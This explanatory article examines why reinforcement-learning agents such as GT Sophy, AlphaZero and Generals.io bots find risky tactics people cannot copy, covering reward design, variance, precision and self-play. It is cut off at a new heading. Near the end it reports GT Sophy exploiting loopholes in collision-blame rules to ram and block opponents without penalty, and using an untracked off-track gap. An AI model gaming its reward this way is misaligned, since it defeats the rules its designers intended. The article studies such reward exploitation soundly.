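# Why reinforcement-learning agents find risky strategies that people cannot safely copy

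## What makes a tactic risky, and for whom

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, gets a numerical score for what follows, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at games including chess, Go and simulated car racing, often with tactics that experts admire but would hesitate to use. Anyone who wants to learn from these programs has to work out whether a strange move is a good idea that people had overlooked, or one that works only for a player that has the program's precision or calculating power, or has nothing to lose in a crash.

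Emily Jones, a world finalist in the racing simulator Gran Turismo, drove a time trial against GT Sophy, a program that the research company Sony AI trained to drive in the game. In the trial, which Gran Turismo's *Race Together* dates to 28 June 2021, GT Sophy beat her best lap by about a second and a half. She was struck by how it often dropped a wheel onto the grass at the edge of the track and then skidded into the turn. "It's like a controlled crash," she said in MIT Technology Review's *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*. "I could maybe do that one in a hundred times." In Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022), she spoke more generally about the program's racing lines and thought she could probably drive them once, but "I would never attempt it in a race".

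Jones guessed that 99 out of 100 attempts at the skid would fail, but GT Sophy used it regularly.

### Reward, return and policy

An agent is a program that chooses actions in a game or simulator and learns from the results. GT Sophy, the agent described in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), reads the state of the game ten times a second, including the car's speed, the load on each tyre and the shape of roughly the next six seconds of track. It then picks one number for throttle or brake and another for steering. After each choice it receives a score, called the reward. The main part of the reward is the distance in metres that the car has gained along the centre line of the track since the last reading. The agent loses points for leaving the course, touching a wall or sliding the tyres.

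The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as a lap or a game. GT Sophy's training episodes lasted 150 seconds, somewhat longer than a lap of the track where Jones raced, so a faster car covered more metres and got a higher return. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, usually on average.

Chess fits the same scheme, but its rewards are much sparser. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the convention that a win earns +1. A draw can count as 0 and a loss as −1, and no move before the last earns anything. The return is then the result of the game, so a policy that gives away a queen on move 20 loses no reward on that move.

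Chess agents commonly learn by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In racing, Wurman and colleagues found that training only against copies left an agent ill-prepared for human drivers. A human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and the agent was then liable to run into the back of the human's car. The researchers added slower and older opponents to the training.

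Two policies can have the same average return but different risks of losing. Suppose one chess policy wins 20 percent of its games and draws the rest, while another wins 60 percent and loses 40 percent. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1, both have an average return of 0.2, so training that maximises the average ranks them equally. A player who needs only a draw in the last round to win a tournament would strongly prefer the first policy, because it never loses.

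### Three things people call risk

Those two chess policies differ in variance, which is how widely a tactic's results spread around their average. The board game Diplomacy provides another example. In 2022 Meta built an agent, Diplodocus, for a version of the game in which players may not talk. When it played Germany, normally a land power, it built fleets, concentrated on taking Scandinavia and left its western border open to France. Any beginner could write the same orders, but their success depends on whether France attacks, and most players controlling France did not. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against the agent, told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players, himself included, could probably improve their average by adopting the opening. He still does not play it in full: "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game".

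The danger for Jones was her own execution error, the difference between the action a player intends and the action that happens. No opponent could spoil her corner, because the GT Sophy car in the time trial was a ghost that she could drive through. A tactic's margin for error is the largest execution error it can absorb before it fails, and driving with the car already half off the road leaves very little. The track, Dragon Trail Seaside, makes this worse because its fast line runs right up to walls.

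People also call a tactic risky when it accepts an early loss for a later gain, as when a chess player sacrifices a piece for an attack. The loss is certain and the gain is still to come, which is uncomfortable even if little can go wrong. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, another top driver, Igor Fraga, tended to catch up a little on GT Sophy at the start of a corner by braking later. He then had to take the corner itself more slowly and lost ground overall, according to Wurman and colleagues. The agent's earlier braking looks like a mistake for a second or so, but it gains time lap after lap without relying on luck.

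A tactic can have one of these properties without the others. The German fleets have high variance but require no precision. A sacrifice that forces checkmate in three has no variance for a player who knows the three moves. Driving with a wheel on the grass leaves a tiny margin for error, but how widely the results vary depends on the driver.

In a hypothetical corner, a driver who keeps the car within 10 centimetres of a certain line, on either side, saves 0.2 seconds compared with the safe way round, but missing by more than that makes the car slide off and loses 4 seconds. Two drivers both aim for the line, and their errors follow a bell curve, but one driver's errors are usually smaller.

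| | Precise driver | Imprecise driver |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (standard deviation) | 3 cm | 10 cm |
| How often the driver misses | about 1 time in 1,200 | about 1 time in 3 |
| Average result | 0.20 s gained | 1.13 s lost |
| Spread of results (standard deviation) | 0.12 s | 1.95 s |

How risky the tactic is depends on who is driving. The imprecise driver's errors are only about three times as large as the precise driver's, but that driver slides off the road about 370 times as often. The 10 centimetres of room equal more than three standard deviations for the precise driver and just one for the imprecise driver, and the probability of exceeding the limit falls steeply between those two points. On an ordinary line with half a metre to spare, both would get round practically every time.

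### Why a copy can fail

Jones left the skid alone because she could not execute it reliably. Reflexes matter in drone racing, though they may not explain her difficulty. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, report that their drone, Swift, has a delay of 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. MonoRace, a Dutch drone that beat three former human world champions in a 2025 race, sends its motors 500 commands a second, according to 张 (2026), in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*.

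In Gran Turismo, reflexes explain much less. Wurman and colleagues retrained GT Sophy with artificial delays of up to 250 milliseconds, about the reaction time of a professional athlete, and it still set superhuman lap times. The exact track map and tyre readings supplied by the game do not seem to fully explain its advantage either. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer agent, which drives from camera views and motion sensors, also held near-perfect lines on a track where a two-time champion's were "skilled but less precise". These experiments removed one advantage at a time, so they do not show whether an agent without any of them would still outperform a human. Repetition is probably part of the explanation, as GT Sophy accumulated more than 45,000 hours of driving, the equivalent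 of over five years without a break.

A person may also manage the action and then not know how to continue. GT Sophy once failed in this way. In its first race against human teams, in July 2021, each car had two policies, a fast one for an empty track and a more cautious one for traffic. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes how one car switched between them in the middle of a corner. The cautious policy took over a car that was going faster, and on a different line, than it would have chosen, and the car spun off into the dirt. A human who copies the first half of an agent's corner faces much the same problem as the cautious policy did. In slower games, the follow-up can come many turns later. Playing England, Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later fought its way back in and finished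 in a very strong position, whereas someone who copied only the retreat would simply have lost the homeland.

The consequences of failure also differ. When an agent crashes in training, it loses some reward and the simulator starts another episode. A person who crashes can lose a championship and, outside the simulator, wreck a car or be injured or killed. How much a crash matters also changes during a race. Kaufmann and colleagues observed that human pilots with a clear lead slow down to avoid crashing, whereas Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time. They concede that it may have risked too much when ahead and too little when behind. A pilot who copied Swift's pace while leading could therefore be copying a weakness. Zijlstra's case is harder to judge. If he cared only about his average score, turning down the German opening would be a mistake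 by his own estimate. It makes sense if he cares more about avoiding a disaster than about adding another good result, and he does say that experienced players learn to value consistency.

Finally, the agent's reward may have left out a rule or consequence that the human faces. The wheel on the grass is also an example of this. According to Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), GT Sophy's off-track penalty in training applied only when more than two tyres had left the tarmac and kerbs, so one wheel on the grass was not penalised in itself. The skid was penalised on that track, because the tyres were sliding, but the agent evidently gained enough from it to outweigh the penalty. Peter Wurman, who led the project, said in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer* that two tyres in the grass is legal in the game, "but not exactly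 what you could do in a real race car". For the public release in Gran Turismo 7, the team changed the agent so that it kept between the lines more. That game has had it as a permanent opponent since November 2023, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026), so players who study it today probably see tidier driving than Jones did.

Tyre wear is a less visible omission, which Sony AI still listed among the open problems for time trials in 2022. A line that slides the tyres may be fastest over one lap but a poor choice for a driver who has to make the same set last for twenty.

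### Ideas that survive rough handling

People can still learn from agents' tactics. Jones would not use the skid in a race, but she learned another tactic from the same session. GT Sophy braked earlier than she did going into the first turn, came out faster and beat her to the next one. Wurman and colleagues record her reaction as "Okay, I should do that instead". She had not noticed the possibility until she saw the agent do it.

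The same policy produced both early braking and the wheel on the grass on the same track, but the two tactics differ in what happens to a driver who gets them slightly wrong. Braking a few metres from the ideal point loses part of the gain, while putting the wheel a little too far onto the grass may make the driver lose control of the car. Zijlstra found a similar difference in Diplomacy. He didn't adopt the full German opening, but he began to push harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia when under attack and to worry less about defending his home centres. He reports that this was generally quite effective and kept him level with the agent for a long time in one of their tournaments.

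Experts can also be too pessimistic about what people can do. In 2026 a table-tennis robot called Ace, also from Sony AI, played a shot that the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura had never thought possible. Nature Asia reports that seeing it made Nakamura believe humans could do it too. His belief doesn't show that they can, but Jones's one in a hundred was also an impression, formed in a time trial that gave each driver 30 minutes.

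The agent's own laps and games show how often a tactic fails for the agent, and a person's error rate shows how likely it is to fail for that person. A player can take over from the position the agent reached to see whether the advantage lasts. Reading the reward function often helps identify which rules and consequences the agent never had to consider.

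## How training leads an agent to tactics people avoid

GT Sophy learned to drop a wheel onto the grass during training, and Meta's agent learned how to use Germany's fleets the same way. Neither Sony AI nor Meta designed these habits. Several features of training push agents towards such tactics, and the first is the quantity that training maximises.

### Average return

Training usually maximises the average return, so the spread of results does not matter unless the designers add a penalty for it. A rare disaster is then acceptable if the ordinary result improves enough to outweigh it. Suppose a new racing line earns an agent 60 extra points a lap but causes a crash on one lap in 200, and the agent loses 3,000 points in each crash. It loses an average of 15 points a lap to crashes, which leaves a gain of about 45. Training will favour the new line, even though the agent's worst laps are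 far worse than before.

An agent rewarded for points or speed can always gain from more of them, however far ahead it is, but an agent rewarded only for winning gets nothing extra for a larger margin of victory. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, in the second way. It learned to maximise its expected score, with wins, draws and losses counted as in the earlier chess example, so a win by a single pawn counted as much as a rout.

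Training scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so AlphaZero has no reason to gamble when it is ahead. Suppose a quiet exchange of pieces wins 95 percent of the time and draws the rest, while a sharp attack captures a queen and wins just as often but loses the other 5 percent. The exchange has an expected score of 0.95 and the attack 0.90, so AlphaZero's objective favours the exchange. An agent rewarded for capturing pieces might well attack. In the 2017 match against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, AlphaZero drew 72 of 100 games and lost none.

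The objective does not always favour caution, though. AlphaZero values a certain draw and a coin flip between winning and losing equally, and from a losing position a gamble may be its best option. When it sacrifices a piece in a good position, it has normally estimated that the expected result is at least as good as with quieter moves. That estimate assumes AlphaZero will play the rest of the game.

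### The cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* contains an example in which two agents learn different routes past a cliff. Each agent moves across a grid one cell at a time and loses 1 point per step. In *LEARN_CW_Script*, Weatherwax's (2007) program that reproduces the example, the grid has 4 rows of 12 cells, with the start and the goal in the bottom corners and the cliff in the ten cells between them. An agent that steps off the cliff loses 100 points and returns to the start.

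```
·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·    top route, 17 steps
·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·    middle route, 15 steps
·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·    edge route, 13 steps
S  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  x  G    x = cliff
```

While it learns, the agent makes the move it currently rates best 90 percent of the time and a random move the other 10 percent, so that it keeps trying alternatives. A quarter of the random moves go down, so an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5 percent chance of accidentally stepping off at each cell.

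The two learning methods are called Q-learning and SARSA. Both store a number Q(s, a) for every cell s and move a, which estimates the return the agent will collect if it makes that move there. After each step they correct the estimate:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the cell where the agent lands. The learning rate α, often 0.1, sets how large each correction is. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but in this example γ is 1. The rules differ only in how they value the next cell. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the moves available there, while SARSA uses the estimate for a′, the move the agent actually makes next, which may be random.

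When a Q-learning agent falls off the edge, it lowers its estimate for moving down from that cell. That estimate settles at −113, a penalty of 100 points for the fall and 13 for walking the whole route again. The estimates for neighbouring cells do not change, because they depend on the best move from the edge cell, which is still to the right. The edge route ends up with a value of −13, better than any other.

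In SARSA, one update in 40 passes the penalty for a fall back to the previous cell, because the agent's next move is a random step down one time in 40. This makes each of the ten cells along the edge nearly 3 points worse on average. The edge route therefore loses more than 25 extra points, while going one row higher adds only two steps, so SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

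During training, the Q-learning agent keeps falling and collects less reward than the SARSA agent. Once it stops making random moves, it walks the edge in 13 steps every time and never falls. SARSA's caution also depends on the random moves. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Peter Stone points out that SARSA reaches the optimal values only if the agent gradually stops making random moves. He adds that Q-learning can reach those values whether or not the random moves stop, provided that the agent keeps trying every move in every cell and its learning rate shrinks suitably.

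A person cannot switch off their mistakes, but can work out how rare they would have to be for the edge to pay. Assume that at every step there is the same small chance p of slipping, that a slip replaces the intended move with a step down, and that a walker who falls starts the same route again. The edge route has ten cells from which a slip is a fall. A fall costs 100 points plus the steps already taken, which range from 2 to 11 and average 6.5. If p is small enough to ignore repeated falls, the average costs are:

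Edge route: 13 + 10p × 106.5 = 13 + 1,065p

Middle route: about 15

A slip on the middle route only drops the walker onto the edge row, and climbing back takes two extra steps. Two slips in a row are too rare to matter here. On average, the walker loses the same number of points on either route when 1,065p = 2, where p is the chance of slipping on each step. That makes p about 0.0019, or one slip in roughly 530 steps. A walker who slips once in 100 steps would lose about 24 points on the edge route and just over 15 on the middle route.

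The agent in training slips 13 times as often as the break-even rate, but the finished Q-learning agent never slips. Someone who watched only the finished agent would see a reliable 13-step route but could not tell how rarely a walker must slip for the route to be worth taking.

### Cheap failures and many attempts

The break-even rate also depends on the penalty for a fall, which the designer of the grid set at 100 points. If the penalty were 10 points, the edge would be the better route for anyone who slipped less than about once in 80 steps. If it were 10,000, the walker would have to slip less than about once in 50,000 steps. An agent in a simulator receives only the penalty that its designers set. Anyone who would suffer more from the same failure needs a wider margin than the agent keeps, even if they are just as precise.

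Because failures do little harm in training, an agent can also make far more attempts than a person. If a tactic works once in 1,000 tries for a beginner, a person who tries it 20 times has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it work at all, and will probably conclude that it doesn't. An agent that tries it a million times will succeed about 1,000 times. Training makes the actions that led to those successes more likely, and the tactic starts to work more often.

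Generals.io, an online strategy game, shows how much an agent can play during training. Each player starts with one base, called the general, on a grid of cells, then gathers an army, takes territory and tries to capture the other player's general. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. Their settings imply about 40 billion turns of play, which would take more than 600 years at the online game's pace of half a second per turn.

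Even so, some successes are too rare to learn from. An untrained agent moving at random on a full-sized board almost never captures the enemy general, so it gets no indication of what wins. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals only two to six steps apart and widened the gap in stages as the agent improved. They also trained on only the quarter of moves whose results were furthest above or below the agent's prediction. Many of the others came from games that were already decided. In separate 24-hour tests, filtering out such moves left agents 150 to 250 points stronger on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a 200-point lead means scoring about 76 percent. Most of the gain came from using the time saved to play new games.

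### No habits to unlearn

People learn a game partly through rules of thumb, some of which reflect what goes wrong when people play. AlphaZero started from random play and knew only the rules of the game. Silver and colleagues report that it still independently discovered the 12 most common human chess openings and played them frequently in training.

David Silver, who worked on both programs, recalled in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor in Go, first rediscovered the standard patterns humans play in the corners of the board, then replaced some of them with its own. He describes self-play as accumulating millions of "micro discoveries". Each has to work only slightly better than what the agent was doing before, but together they can look as foreign to experts as AlphaGo's Move 37.

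An agent can also find such tactics after learning from human games. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained an earlier Generals.io agent to imitate play from 16,320 games featuring strong human players. The reward then determined which habits the agent kept. They say it went on to move its armies in ways that even the top players had not shown.

### Precision changes the best tactic

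An agent's errors shrink as it trains, and this can turn a bad tactic into a good one. In the previous section's hypothetical corner, the fast line was worth the risk only for the precise driver. An agent whose typical error there fell from 10 to 3 centimetres would at first learn to avoid the line and later learn to use it. It can make this change gradually, moving a little closer to the limit whenever its control allows.

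SARSA would do much the same on the grid if its random moves became rarer. When 2.5 percent of its steps go down by accident, it stays away from the cliff, but below about 0.2 percent the route along the edge scores better. The 2026 Generals.io agent learned with PPO, a training method that makes moves more likely when their results are better than the agent expected. The games come from the agent's current policy, including its random choices, so a tactic that this randomness would ruin scores badly, as in SARSA. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the project, Straka (2026) reports that this randomness fell sharply early in training and then very slowly.

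A tactic that appears only late in training may depend on precision that the agent lacked earlier. Researchers can find out when a tactic first appeared by saving copies of the agent as it trains. If the less precise early copies already used the tactic successfully, it probably tolerates more error.

### What self-play adds and distorts

An agent that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. Once it finds a winning trick, its opponent has the trick too, so the agent has to find a counter to keep improving. This is a large part of why self-play can make an agent better than every human it might have learned from.

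The opponent is also as precise as the agent. If it always sees through a trap, setting that trap earns no reward in training, and the agent may never learn to set it for humans who would fall into it. The agent may also reject a good plan because of a reply that hardly any human would find. A position with only one safe defence can carry little risk for an agent that reliably finds it, but a person who copies the moves leading there has to find it too.

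Making the opponent err at random does not solve this. When Straka and Schmid trained their agent against opponents that chose moves with some randomness, it concentrated on punishing random mistakes at the expense of sound play, so they had the opponents always play their top-rated move instead. Human errors differ from random ones because people tend to miss particular kinds of threat.

Self-play can also settle on a style that is good but flawed. After learning from human games, the 2025 agent ranked around 150th on the Generals.io ladder, the public ranking of players. Self-play with reward only for winning or losing lifted it to about 100th, but Straka recounts that every run ended in the same extremely aggressive style, gathering an army and attacking. Players who knew how to defend beat it. Anyone who copied this aggression as a superhuman insight would have copied a weakness that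 training had not yet removed.

Straka and Schmid corrected the style with reward shaping, adding small rewards for gaining land, army and castles (cells that produce soldiers) relative to the opponent. The agent with shaping took fewer unnecessary risks and beat the one without it in 71.9 percent of their games. The extra rewards followed a formula that provably leaves the best possible strategy unchanged, but no agent in a game this large trains long enough to reach that strategy. In practice, different weights on land, army and castles produced visibly different players. One expanded harder, another hoarded soldiers and another went for castles. A striking preference in an agent's play may come from this kind of training aid.

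The 2026 agent needed neither human games nor shaping, which Straka attributes to a simulator about 10,000 times faster than the old one. Straka and colleagues tested the effect of shaping separately, on smaller boards. Agents trained with shaping led those without it by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training and by 90 after 48. The researchers suspect the lead would keep shrinking, but they did not run the test long enough to find out.

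### How the Generals.io agents differ from people

During two months on the public ladder in 2026, the new agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games and ranked first in all ten weekly rankings. By 20 September it had won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the game's best player ever. Others have since built on the published code, and Straka wrote in the walkthrough that the agent had fallen to second.

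Straka and colleagues measured how well this agent plays but did not record how its tactics differ from people's. The documented differences come from the 2025 agent. When two armies approached each other, it made sidesteps and other unexpected movements, including those that Straka and Schmid had not seen from top players. It left small islands of its own cells inside enemy territory and launched surprise attacks from them. It also left the fighting to make distant moves that helped only later. Straka and Schmid relate this to the agent's view of the whole board, which most players do not maintain.

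None of this proves the moves were good. The 2025 agent won only about 10 percent of its games against the top five players. It also had obvious faults, such as getting stuck in dead ends between mountains or capturing castles while under attack. Its successor is a safer example to follow. EklipZ, who wrote the strongest of the older hand-programmed bots, called the successor's ability to move armies through complex situations "phenomenal", although that is one expert's impression.

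The successor also seems to estimate well what is hidden in the fog. Straka and colleagues examined a component of the agent's network that gives more weight to some parts of the board than to others. Between the first contact with the enemy and the discovery of the general, it gave the most weight to the correct block of nine cells on 32 percent of turns, compared with 1.6 percent for random guessing. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish that the agent bases its moves on the estimate. Marching deep into enemy territory before finding the general can win the game or waste the army. If the agent does use the estimate, such a march is much more likely to succeed for it than for most people, who would be guessing where the general is.

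A discount factor below 1 would have made the agent more reckless, even with the same definition of winning. Straka kept the factor at exactly 1 because a lower value makes an early win worth more than a late one. An agent that is ahead then hurries and takes risks, while one that is behind stalls to put off its defeat. For example, if a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and the factor is 0.999 per turn, a certain win 730 turns away, about the average length of a training game, is worth 0.48. An all-out attack that wins at once four times in five, and otherwise loses at once, is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The agent would therefore attack, although waiting would win every time. With a factor of 1, waiting is worth 1 and the attack is still worth 0.6, so the agent would wait.

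An agent rewarded only for winning, and not for speed, can still favor quick wins if its discount factor makes later rewards worth less. So it is worth checking the discount factor before treating a violent finish as good technique.

### Agents that play it safe

Agents are not always bolder than people. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in 20 new text-based games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players get five attempts to work out the rules, or ten in the harder games. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface as the agents.

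Li and colleagues compared the three highest-scoring people in each game with agents that used Claude Opus 5 and six ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the agents repeated themselves more than the people did. On a scale where 1 means an identical sequence of actions, consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.66 for the agents and 0.54 for the people. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33 percent), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22 percent).

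An agent playing GemForge, a game about combining gems, failed with one combination of higher-grade gems. It later wrote itself instructions that ruled out every combination of that kind, including one that would have worked. Its last three scores were all 83, though 791 was possible.

The comparison somewhat overstates people's appetite for risk. The human players were the best of a larger group, selected for their highest single score, and the researchers paid bonuses for the highest scores. Both the selection and the bonuses favor players who try different things and occasionally find something excellent. One of the six agent methods kept no memory between attempts, so some repetition was expected from it. Li and colleagues also note that repeated results from the same player are not independent, and that similar actions need not mean the same strategy. People also did not always explore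 more. In Model Auditor, which requires patient testing of an unfamiliar machine, the two best human players had stopped testing entirely by the fifth attempt.

The result still gives reason to doubt that machines are inherently bold. The language-model agents lacked most of the conditions that produce daring tactics in self-play. They had five or ten attempts, while the Generals.io agent had millions of games, so one failure could make them abandon an idea permanently. They began with what their models had absorbed from human writing, including expectations about how workplaces and recipes normally function. They stored their experience in notes and records of past play, and the network itself did not change, so they could not gradually learn more precise execution through practice. An agent in a fast simulator would have kept trying gem combinations at random, since each attempt would take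 almost no time, and would very probably have found the one that worked.

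## Checking how often the agent itself fails, in racing

A tactic that looks reckless may almost never fail for the agent, or it may fail often and still be worthwhile because a crash in a simulator has so little consequence. A video of the agent's best lap looks the same in both cases, so a driver who wants to copy the tactic first needs to know how often the agent fails. There is good data on this for GT Sophy, because Wurman and colleagues published its reward formulas, an outline of its training code and the times of whole batches of laps.

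### What GT Sophy's reward encouraged

GT Sophy makes ten decisions a second. After each one, it receives a reward that is a weighted sum of the terms below, with weights that the researchers tuned by hand for each track. A plain letter is a value before the step, and a letter with a prime (′) is the value after it.

| Term | Reward before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | l′ − l, where l is the distance in metres along the centre line (zero while off course) |
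| Leaving the course | −(o′ − o) × v′², where o is the total time off course and v the speed in km/h |
| Touching a wall | −(w′ − w) × v′², where w is the total time in contact with a wall |
| Sliding | minus the sum, over the four tyres, of slip ratio (at most 1) × slip angle |
| Passing | metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative if the opponent gains |
| Any collision | −1 |
| Hitting a car from behind | −(difference between the two cars' velocities)² |
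| Unsporting collision | −1, at the Circuit de la Sarthe only |

Squaring the speed makes the penalty for a trip off the course at 200 km/h four times as large as for an equally long one at 100 km/h. At Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, the squared penalty grew too large, so the researchers used unsquared speed and doubled the penalty in two chicanes that are easy to cut. They also dropped the sliding term on that track.

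GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 per step, so a reward's weight halved with every 6.6 seconds of delay. A spin therefore lowered its discounted return mainly through penalties and lost distance over about the next 15 seconds, with very little effect from anything later.

An agent that loses so little by failing might well gamble, unless its training discouraged widely spread results. GT Sophy's training method, QR-SAC, estimates that spread. It trains a policy together with a critic, a network that predicts the return from each action. An ordinary critic predicts only the expected return, while the one in QR-SAC predicts 32 values, ranging from a very bad outcome to a very good one. A designer who wanted a cautious agent could use the lowest of these to steer the policy away from actions that occasionally end in disaster.

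Wurman and colleagues did not do this. Their method adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as small as possible:

J = average of [α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a))]

Here π(a|s) is how likely the policy is to choose action a in situation s. Q₁ and Q₂ come from two separately trained critics, and each is the mean of that critic's 32 numbers. If all 32 predictions for one steering angle are 50, while for another angle 31 are 52 and the last is −12, both sets average 50, so the formula does not favour the safer angle. Taking the lower of the two critics protects against overestimated returns but does not penalise spread. The first part of the formula, with α set to 0.01, gives the agent a small incentive to keep varying its actions.

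The 32 predictions made the agent faster but did not make it averse to risk. Without them, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human time at Lago Maggiore, one of its three test tracks.

The critic estimates the value of each next step using an action sampled from the policy, including its random variation. Training therefore probably eliminated racing lines that left no room for error, as SARSA does in the cliff-walking example. In evaluation runs, the agent stops randomly varying its actions, so it drives more steadily than it did in training.

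### One hundred laps

In July 2021, three of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers each tried to beat GT Sophy's time on one track, with its ghost to follow.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | GT Sophy's lap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s | 1.547 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s | 0.217 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s | 1.808 s |

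A single fast lap could be luck, so Wurman and colleagues plotted 100 laps by the time-trial agent on each track and compared them with the best laps of thousands of players. At Seaside and Sarthe, all 100 beat the best human lap on record. The result was closer at Maggiore, where GT Sophy's average lap about equaled the best lap by any of more than 17,700 players, who could try as often as they liked.

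At Seaside, Jones saw the agent skid with a wheel on the grass. Suppose that GT Sophy used this skid on every lap and that a failed skid would have made the lap slower than the human record. If the skid failed on 3 percent of laps, the chance of completing 100 laps without a failure would be only about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). On these assumptions, the agent's failure rate is probably below 3 percent, whereas Jones guessed that her own would be 99 percent.

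A second experiment tested whether recklessness made the agents fast. The researchers trained five agents for Maggiore with the penalty for leaving the course and five without it. With the penalty, the agents averaged 114.47 seconds and stayed within the track limits on 98 percent of laps. Without it, they were slower, averaging 115.07 seconds, and stayed within the limits on 90 percent of laps. This may be partly because the agents earned no progress reward while off course, so cutting a corner gained them little in training.

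A small difference in how often an agent stays on the track each lap becomes a large one over a race. An agent that stays on the track on 98 percent of laps has a 67 percent chance of completing 20 laps without leaving it, compared with 12 percent for an agent that stays on for 90 percent. Leaving the track can bring a time penalty in a race even without a crash, so a driver planning to copy a line for a whole race needs to know the chance of staying on the track throughout.

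These results suggest that GT Sophy drove precisely enough to complete, lap after lap, lines that would be gambles for nearly anyone else. All 15 training runs at Maggiore, each from a different random start, reached superhuman times, so luck in training does not explain it either. Most took about 10 days and the slowest took 25. The researchers also tested the agent at 5 to 60 actions a second and found no substantial gain above 10, so the precision did not come from very rapid corrections. A human's wheel and pedals send 60 readings a second.

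At Sarthe, the agent had unusual help with its mistakes. Whenever it lost control during an evaluation, the training system saved the moment just before and used it as a starting point for further practice. A human driver could use the same method in a simulator more easily than they could copy the skid.

A failure rate also describes only one saved version of an agent, and another version may have a different rate. GT Sophy's skills kept fluctuating after its overall performance had levelled off, so a later version might be slightly better at passing on the straights but slightly worse at handling a chicane. For the races of October 2021, the researchers chose from thousands of saved versions using lap times, collision counts, tournaments between the versions and the opinions of test drivers.

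### How the penalties set its boldness

How much risk GT Sophy took around other cars depended heavily on what the researchers rewarded. When they rewarded progress alone and the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, because following earned a large reward without risking a collision. The passing reward in the table added an incentive to overtake. In races against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, teams of agents trained without that reward averaged 14.88 points, compared with 19.73 for teams trained with it. A score of 19.5 would have been a tie.

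Penalties for collisions had the opposite effect. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes an agent trained with very large penalties. In a race, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone. An agent trained with moderate penalties sometimes braked for no good reason when another car came near, partly because the penalty applied even when the other driver was at fault.

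The team then tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards, the officials who judge racing incidents. Every version of the rules had loopholes, and the agent found ways to hit other cars without a penalty. In a test just over a week before the first match against human champions in July 2021, GT Sophy rammed opponents out of its way and blocked them aggressively. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify it.

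Wurman and colleagues solved this with a mixture of penalties. A small penalty for every collision, whoever was to blame, closed the loopholes. The agent received larger penalties for hitting a car from behind and, at Sarthe, for collisions it had probably caused. When the team later removed parts of this mixture, the agents became notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards found all the altered versions much too unsportsmanlike.

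Agents trained only against the game's standard computer drivers caused many collisions, because those drivers behave too much alike to prepare an agent for other opponents. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually ends in a crash, so they kept away and lost places.

A driver who wants to copy one of GT Sophy's bold passes therefore needs to know how heavily the agent was penalized for collisions. The same training method produced an agent that rams, one that parks at the roadside and one that beat the champions. Some of GT Sophy's bold moves in July also depended on people giving way. Takuma Miyazono, a member of the human team, recalled in *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* that the agent pushed drivers off the track in corners and that they had to hold back to avoid it. Against drivers who did not hold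 back, the same moves would have caused more collisions.

### Why practice against copies was not enough

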